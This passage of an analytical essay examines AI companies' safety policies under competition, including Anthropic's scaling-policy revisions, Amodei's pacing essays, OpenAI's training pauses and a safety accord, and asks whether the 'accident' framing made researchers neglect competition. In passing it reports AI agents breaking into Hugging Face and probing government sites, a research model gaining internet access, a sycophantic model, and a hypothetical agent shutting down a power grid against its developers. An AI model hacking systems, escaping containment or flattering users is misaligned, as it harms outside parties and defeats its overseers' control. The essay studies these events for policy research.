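Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe directed in 2019, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. However, Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it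 might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and moved away from firm commitments of this kind. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", that remained in version 3.4 in July. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the policy as now separating what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review.

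Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its safety policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also said that the capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. That would be a reason to rewrite the thresholds even if Anthropic had no rivals, so it does not explain why the policy needs an appendix on competitors. The more natural explanation is that what Anthropic is willing to promise depends partly on what its competitors do.

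The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz described the main change as the end of a commitment to hold back certain models. He reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. If they are right, the revision may have made restraint harder for everyone, since a company is less likely to hold back if it doubts that its rivals will keep their promises.

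Even so, a developer that holds back alone can reduce the risk if its rival then needs to cut fewer corners to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Amodei ten years after the 2016 paper

Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that the risks of AI include loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He added that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make these risks "more acute".

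In his account, competition worsens the three risks on his list rather than adding a fourth. This is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's view of structure as a perspective. Karnofsky treated racing in much the same way in 2016, as a reason to expect more accidents.

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

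His plan had three steps, each of which needed more parties to agree than the one before.

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to make its competitors do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
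3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether each side complied.

Under this plan, Anthropic would let outsiders inspect its work without waiting for anyone else, but it would accept limits on speed only if its competitors did too.

In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) linked to the 2016 paper as early work on understanding and addressing AI's risks. He then wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they "are willing (or required) to hold it back". The 2016 paper dealt with training and oversight, but not with the decision to hold a system back, which the managers of the faulty cleaning robot got wrong.

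Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argued that a "race to the top" can counteract it. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that applicants might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

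There is some evidence for this more hopeful kind of race. Two months after Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations. But OpenAI might have done this anyway, because it was under heavy pressure over the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei also admitted that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

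### A leading company that asks everyone to slow down

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but did not want him to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race and would benefit from all of Amodei's proposals. Writing two months before Anthropic went public, he accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

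A limit on the speed of AI development can help the leading developer even if it applies to everyone. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and a new rule halves the speed of both. The rival then needs twelve months to reach the point where Anthropic is now. Anthropic would also progress more slowly, but its lead would last longer.

Karpf was also sceptical of the evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no such power, and would work beside entry-level employees whose jobs Karpf had seen advertised at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at the company. Paying evaluators as much as employees would not solve the problem if the money came from Anthropic's own investors.

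This argument is structural because it predicts the evaluators' behaviour from who pays them, without assuming that anyone is dishonest. But it fits voluntary evaluation better than the law Amodei later proposed. In November he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for government power to block releases and even training. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. These proposals are hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, although Anthropic would still gain if the law mainly required what the company already does.

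Talking about competition can benefit companies in other ways too. It spreads the blame for their decisions and makes rules that bind their rivals sound like a public service. A reputation for caution attracts staff, as Amodei's account of recruitment shows. Even frightening warnings can be useful, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

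The statements may still be true, since a company in a race to the bottom might sincerely want a rule that also serves its interests. But that interest makes Amodei's essays weak evidence of how strongly competition affects Anthropic. What the company gave up when its rivals had not agreed to do the same is better evidence.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, dates the delay from November to January. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models, those that advance the state of the art, until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each such model before using it to help improve future models.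 Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The group thought the estimate was slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

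| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work | Lifland |
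| Wait 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting periods help less than one might hope because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates all come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent, and they assume that companies keep up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Even 126 days is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the original plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

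We also can't learn much from a delay this short about how much Anthropic would sacrifice. Six weeks could cost it some sales, but investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. That is weak evidence, since the price had been volatile and investors were also reacting to the rest of the essay. The halt to general releases could cost much more, depending on how long the filters take.

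Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. But Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so brings a short-term disadvantage.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its coming Astra model and was pausing some of the work. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this risk and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for greater caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training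 and moved resources to safety. The slowdown was brief, as OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

By then, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. The next day Amodei published his first essay. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

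OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, without waiting for a joint pause. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the stricter containment that followed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

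During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

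OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is the clearest evidence that developers do not always give in to competition. In April 2025, the company released a model that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, it had a similar kind of warning about another model and held that one back, although its rivals were at least as strong. Ignoring the warning had become riskier, because the company had just been through a widely reported break-in and its president was due at the White House the next day.

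The pauses may also have been less of a sacrifice than they appear. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it could probably put some of the capacity freed by a training pause to good use. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Basu also mentioned a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. He does not say in his summary whether they did so because of competition.

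Both companies were willing to stop some of their work for days or weeks without a matching promise from their rivals, but they wanted others to join a longer slowdown. OpenAI called for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures that "shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A real but limited effect of competition would explain this behavior, because a company with a lead of a few months would keep it after an eleven-day pause but lose it after a year. The companies could also want credit for restraint while giving up little. A longer pause by one company while its main rival kept going would help to distinguish the two explanations.

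### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

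The accord calls for four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should confirm that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should also assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

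These measures mostly address misuse and accidents in the 2016 sense. They could catch a dangerous model before release, and a board committee might overrule a manager who is in a hurry. But they don't change the reward for finishing first. The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue under it.

The accord also creates no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company could therefore save time by skimping on its audits while its rivals kept their word, at least until someone noticed. The auditors might make such skimping less likely, and they could also support a later agreement on speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see one another's progress. Under the accord, however, the auditors' job is to assess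 each company's controls, not to report its progress to competitors.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown less than three weeks before the signing, and Nvidia sells the chips that companies buy to develop AI faster. Both men could probably sign the accord only because it did not address the pace of development.

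## Whether the accident framing caused researchers to neglect competition

In 2018 Dafoe called the risks that arise among competing agents "relatively neglected", but he did not blame the accident framing for this. The framing is to blame only if three things are true: people wrote little about competition, technical safety researchers in particular wrote little about it, and those researchers would probably have written more if the field had not defined its subject as accidents.

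### How much people wrote about competition

Economists were modelling patent races by 1979, as Gan notes, and Armstrong and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in 2013. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) modelled a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster, and asked which incentives would make developers behave more safely. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research. It also mentioned an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor, so some of these researchers were already thinking about market structure.

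In November 2026, Gan called competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and presented an estimate of its size as the new contribution. Researchers had produced much more theory about the mechanism than measurements of it, and even Gan's estimate relies on assumed speeds and risks.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough measure of how often competition appears in published lists and classifications of AI risks. By 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, with most of the risks sorted into 24 types. One type, "competitive dynamics", is a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It appears in 21 percent of the documents but makes up only 1 percent of the risks. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals in conflict with people's, appears in 49 percent of the documents and makes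 up 7 percent of the risks. These percentages are rounded, but they suggest that a document that mentions competition typically lists about one risk of that type, while one that mentions misalignment lists about three.

This count misses documents that discuss competition as a cause of risks without listing it as a risk. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, has a section on how competition can push developers into riskier approaches even if most of them would prefer to be careful. The agenda is among the 74 documents, but the repository does not record competitive dynamics in it or in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

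The second edition of that report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discusses competition without listing it as a risk. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its two systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The pressure to put speed before risk management appears later, as one reason all these risks are hard to manage. Other reasons include poor understanding of how models work and developers' incentives to keep important information to themselves. The report adds that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI.

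It is reasonable to treat competition this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms rather than starting a disaster by itself. It may affect how thoroughly developers test, how large a safety margin they leave and when they deploy. Clarke and Whittlestone, who see structure as a perspective, would presumably agree. Still, someone who reads only the international report's headings will find two categories close to misuse and accidents, and a third that isn't about competition.

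The repository also cannot show whether attention to competition fell after the 2016 paper, because 93 percent of its documents appeared after 2020.

### Whether competition deserved more attention

A topic that gets 1 percent of the attention is neglected only if it deserves more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assess the same 24 types of risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

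The table shows the five types of risk that the experts rated most severe if organisations and governments take no additional measures. The second column comes from Slattery and colleagues.

| Type of risk | Documents that list it | Experts who claimed expertise in it | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
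| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 37% | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Competition tied for the highest severity, yet it had the fewest experts of the five and appeared in the fewest documents. Only five of the 24 types had fewer experts, while 125 experts claimed expertise in misalignment. We would expect roughly this pattern if the field had neglected competition.

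But the experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, and people who choose to study competition probably worry about it more than others do. When all 272 could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. The difference could mean that the specialists exaggerate the danger or that the other experts underestimate it. The ratings are also very close together, and a single catastrophe could fit several categories. If a company racing its competitors released a model that helped terrorists build a weapon, the harm would involve competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

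The experts also considered a future in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6 to 7 percent, one of the largest drops, while the chance for misalignment fell by about 8 points to 9 percent. If these estimates are right, work on competition could be unusually worthwhile. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall. They also described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

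### What companies and universities published

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 (about one in eight) dealt with safety or reliability. A language model sorted those into eight categories by title and abstract. The companies' papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. The companies consistently gave low priority to policy and governance and to the risks of products already in use.

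This is only indirect evidence about competition, because none of the eight categories is specifically about rivalry between developers. A paper on that subject would probably have gone under policy and governance, along with papers on technical standards and disclosure rules.

The sample also misses much of the relevant research. Except for papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own websites, a paper qualified only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "GPT". A paper that models a race mathematically need not contain any of these terms. The institutions sampled did not include AI governance research centres such as GovAI. The count begins in January 2020, six months after Askell and colleagues published their paper on competition.

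*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is narrower still. It covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and defines safe AI development as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. Work on competition fell outside that definition, so the study could not have shown that company researchers neglected it. Its scope does suggest that the misuse and accident categories influenced what people thought to count.

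### Four research agendas

Research agendas are better evidence of what technical researchers thought their colleagues should study. Four agendas published between 2017 and 2025 differ considerably in how they treat competition.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, turned several of the 2016 problems into small computer puzzles. Çağatan and Zhao later gave these puzzles to language models. They are useful for testing whether a system games its reward or copes with new conditions. None of them includes a rival developer or a launch date.

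In contrast, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), usually called ARCHES, includes unsafe development races among the conditions that could lead to catastrophe. It organises research by how many people and AI systems are involved, from one person instructing one system to many people with many systems. Both authors had technical backgrounds, so technical training did not stop people from taking competition seriously. (Critch later co-wrote *TASRA*, and Krueger wrote the post attacking the words "accident" and "misuse".)

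*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) is closer to the 2016 paper, which Schulman and Steinhardt had helped to write. Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". The last concerns the wider setting in which people use AI, but its main proposals are to use machine learning to improve cyberdefence and to help institutions make better decisions. Neither is about how rivalry between AI developers affects their own decisions on safety.

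Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names structural risks but sets them aside. It defines them as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or improving one system's alignment or safety controls. This is a stricter form of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, because a harm doesn't count as structural if any one of these changes would have prevented it.

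The difference matters for failures that competition helps to cause. Suppose a company skips a month of testing because a rival is about to launch, and its AI agent then knowingly shuts down a power grid against the developers' wishes. A better aligned agent would not have done so, so the harm counts as misalignment, however much the rival's launch contributed. Byrnes's example of a war between two countries' obedient AI systems is more likely to count as structural. DeepMind says that its areas of risk overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures, for which it recommends combining the remedies for each area involved. But it offers no specific remedies for structural risks.

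The paper gives two reasons for leaving structural risks out of its scope. They are a much larger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and they are harder for an AI developer to address, since they often require new norms or institutions. DeepMind also sets aside mistakes, where a system does not know it will cause harm, because it expects ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. The paper therefore focuses on misuse and misalignment.

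DeepMind still addresses competition. Its paper calls technical solutions "only half of the picture", and the company hopes to help build agreement on standards, partly to prevent a race to the bottom. The paper also argues that technical research can make regulation easier, because if developers can train a model towards any target they choose, a government can require behaviour that is hard to define precisely.

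Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors, so his co-authors almost certainly knew about the structural critique. His participation also fits his 2018 view that AI safety and AI governance are separate fields with complementary work.

DeepMind's second reason is less persuasive when applied to its own conduct. No developer can impose a rule on the whole industry, but each can decide how long to test a model before release and who can stop a launch. Competition affects safety partly through those decisions, and a developer is well placed to study them.

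Three of the four agendas thus give technical researchers little reason to study competition between developers. *Foundational Challenges*, outside this group, is an exception. It suggests that technical researchers look for incentives and technical loopholes that might lead developers not to adopt safe practices, and work with legal and business experts to predict how developers would respond to regulation. It is therefore plausible that technical researchers paid less attention to competition than others did, but the sample is small, and other agendas might give a different impression.

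### Researchers who crossed the boundary

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about competition from inside OpenAI only three years after the 2016 paper. They recommended that developers share information about risks and benefits, collaborate on technical problems, be more open about their work and create incentives to meet high safety standards. Their paper shows that a leading AI company would publish such research. It is weaker evidence of whether technical researchers neglected competition, because the three came from philosophy, policy, and law and economics.

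Paul Christiano is a more direct counterexample, because he had co-written the 2016 paper and was doing technical research at OpenAI. In March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, he published the forum post *What failure looks like*. In one of its two scenarios, people use machine learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits, and these goals gradually diverge from what people really want. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

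The scenario combines the two views of AI risk. The poor measures are much like the faulty objective functions of the 2016 paper, and competition gives people a reason to keep using them after they notice the problem. A better measure would help only if those who adopted it did not fall too far behind their competitors.

Christiano made a related point in a 2019 talk, using "alignment tax" to mean the extra resources needed to build an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Reducing that tax would make it easier for a developer to be careful in a race, as Dafoe had also argued. A technical paper on aligning models with fewer resources may therefore be partly a response to competition even if it never mentions a rival, and a count based on titles and abstracts would miss it.

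Governance research was growing at the same time. Dafoe's agenda appeared in 2018 and CSET opened in 2019. Amodei, the 2016 paper's first author, was publicly warning of a race to the bottom by 2026. The accident framing did not prevent the people who introduced it from thinking about competition. It may have had more effect on newcomers, since a student who learns the subject from a list of five technical problems may not know what the list leaves out.

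### Other reasons for the gap

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk for the narrow focus of company research. In their view, this philosophy treats the model as the source of danger and so draws attention away from how people use it. That resembles the accident framing, but they trace it to writers such as Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), whereas Amodei and colleagues had tried to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligence. Bostrom's ideas are also an awkward explanation for the neglect of competition, because he co-wrote the best-known mathematical model of an AI race.

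Division of labour explains more of the neglect than the accident framing does. Amodei said in 2016 that not everyone could work on everything, and Dafoe divided the subject between safety and governance two years later. The division also predates the accident framing, since *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) had already put economics, law and ethics, and computer science under separate headings. Research on competition did grow elsewhere, as it should have if technical researchers were leaving the topic to others.

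The framing may still have contributed to the neglect, because the name of a field can affect how people value different kinds of work. If "AI safety" means technical work on the system, a student who wants to make AI safer may not realise that studying product launches would also help. In that case, the framing would have reinforced an existing division rather than created it.

Researchers' training probably mattered too. A doctorate in machine learning teaches someone to train a model and measure what it does, but not to interview managers or estimate how many customers a company loses by launching late. Many of the people who have written most directly about competition, including Zwetsloot, Dafoe, Trammell and Gan, are political scientists or economists. This is only a tendency, since Christiano, Critch and Krueger are technical researchers who have also written about competition.

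Accidents were also easier than competition to study in experiments. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could test immediately, and in 2016 they could not yet reproduce competition between AI companies in a laboratory. Language models have since made it easy to simulate customers, voters and teams of agents. El and Zou trained models to compete for sales in 2025, and Paliskara and colleagues compared shared and separate agents in 2026. Technical researchers took up these topics once they had suitable tools, and they did not have to abandon the accident framing first. The timing suggests that a lack of tools had held this work back, but the whole field was growing quickly, so some increase would probably have happened anyway.

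A lack of observed harm can discourage research in a similar way. Stein wrote in *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) that the structural risks of AI agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. Stein was referring to large numbers of agents that act quickly and alike, such as financial agents that might withdraw money at the same moment and cause a bank run. This is quite different from rivalry between developers, so Stein's judgement doesn't imply that competition has done no harm. Stein was also writing four months before hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in attacking Hugging Face, although that happened during an evaluation, not in the widespread commercial use that Stein had in mind.

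Stein's study also shows that researchers can investigate a structural risk before it causes harm. It tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents take actions such as reading files, sending emails or making payments. Over 16 months, tools for acting directly on the outside world rose from 27 to 65 percent of use. Part of the work was a trial with British financial authorities, who could use this kind of monitoring to see payment tools spreading before those tools cause trouble. Similar research on competition would need records of when companies cut or extended their safety tests, and what their rivals were doing at the time. Only the companies have those records, whereas Stein could collect most of the data for the study from public websites.

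The evidence on funding is mixed. Open Philanthropy's recommendation of the 2016 paper may well have attracted people to the five problems. But in 2019 it committed $55 million to establish CSET, which studied policy. By supporting both kinds of work, Open Philanthropy may have reinforced the boundary between them without reducing the total amount of research on competition.

A company might publish a general paper on competitive races but be reluctant to let its staff describe how a rival's launch shortened the company's own safety tests. Strauss and colleagues provide some support for the claim that companies avoid awkward subjects. After dividing the credit for joint papers among institutions, they found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation, a ratio of more than six to one, compared with a little over two to one for generative AI as a whole.

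Yet universities studied the risks of deployed products only a little more than companies did. Papers on misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and several similar topics made up 6 percent of the universities' research and 4 percent of the companies'. Commercial interests therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless they also influence universities. Strauss and colleagues think it is partly because companies withhold the data outsiders would need.

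Published papers may also understate how much research companies do on competition. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions, but nobody seems to have collected the data needed to compare them. A first step would be to count how often technical safety papers discussed competition before and after June 2016. A drop could mean that the accident framing caused the neglect, but it could also reflect an influx of machine learning researchers who had never been interested in economics. A better test would follow researchers over time and compare those who adopted the framing with similar colleagues who did not. If the adopters then wrote less about competition, the framing would be a more likely cause, though some of them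 might have adopted it because their interests had already changed.

Job moves could help isolate the influence of employers. Strauss and colleagues note that researchers constantly move between universities and company laboratories. If people stop publishing on competition when they join a company and start again when they leave, the employer is probably responsible. If they keep publishing on the same subjects, their training or personal interests are a better explanation.

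Funders could compare the proposals they receive from two calls sent to similar researchers, one listing only technical problems and the other also inviting work on release decisions. If the second call drew a much larger share of proposals about competition, that would suggest that many researchers study whatever funders ask for. The comparison should include rejected proposals, because published papers show only the projects that were funded.

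The effect of the framing itself is the easiest to test. Suppose 200 machine learning students each read a short introduction to AI safety and then propose a research project. Half, chosen at random, read about accidents and misuse, and the other half read the same text with an added page on competition and incentives. If 5 students in the first group and 20 in the second propose work on competition, the added page has raised the share from 5 to 20 percent. The students might just be repeating what they had read, so the researchers would need to check several years later what each student went on to study.
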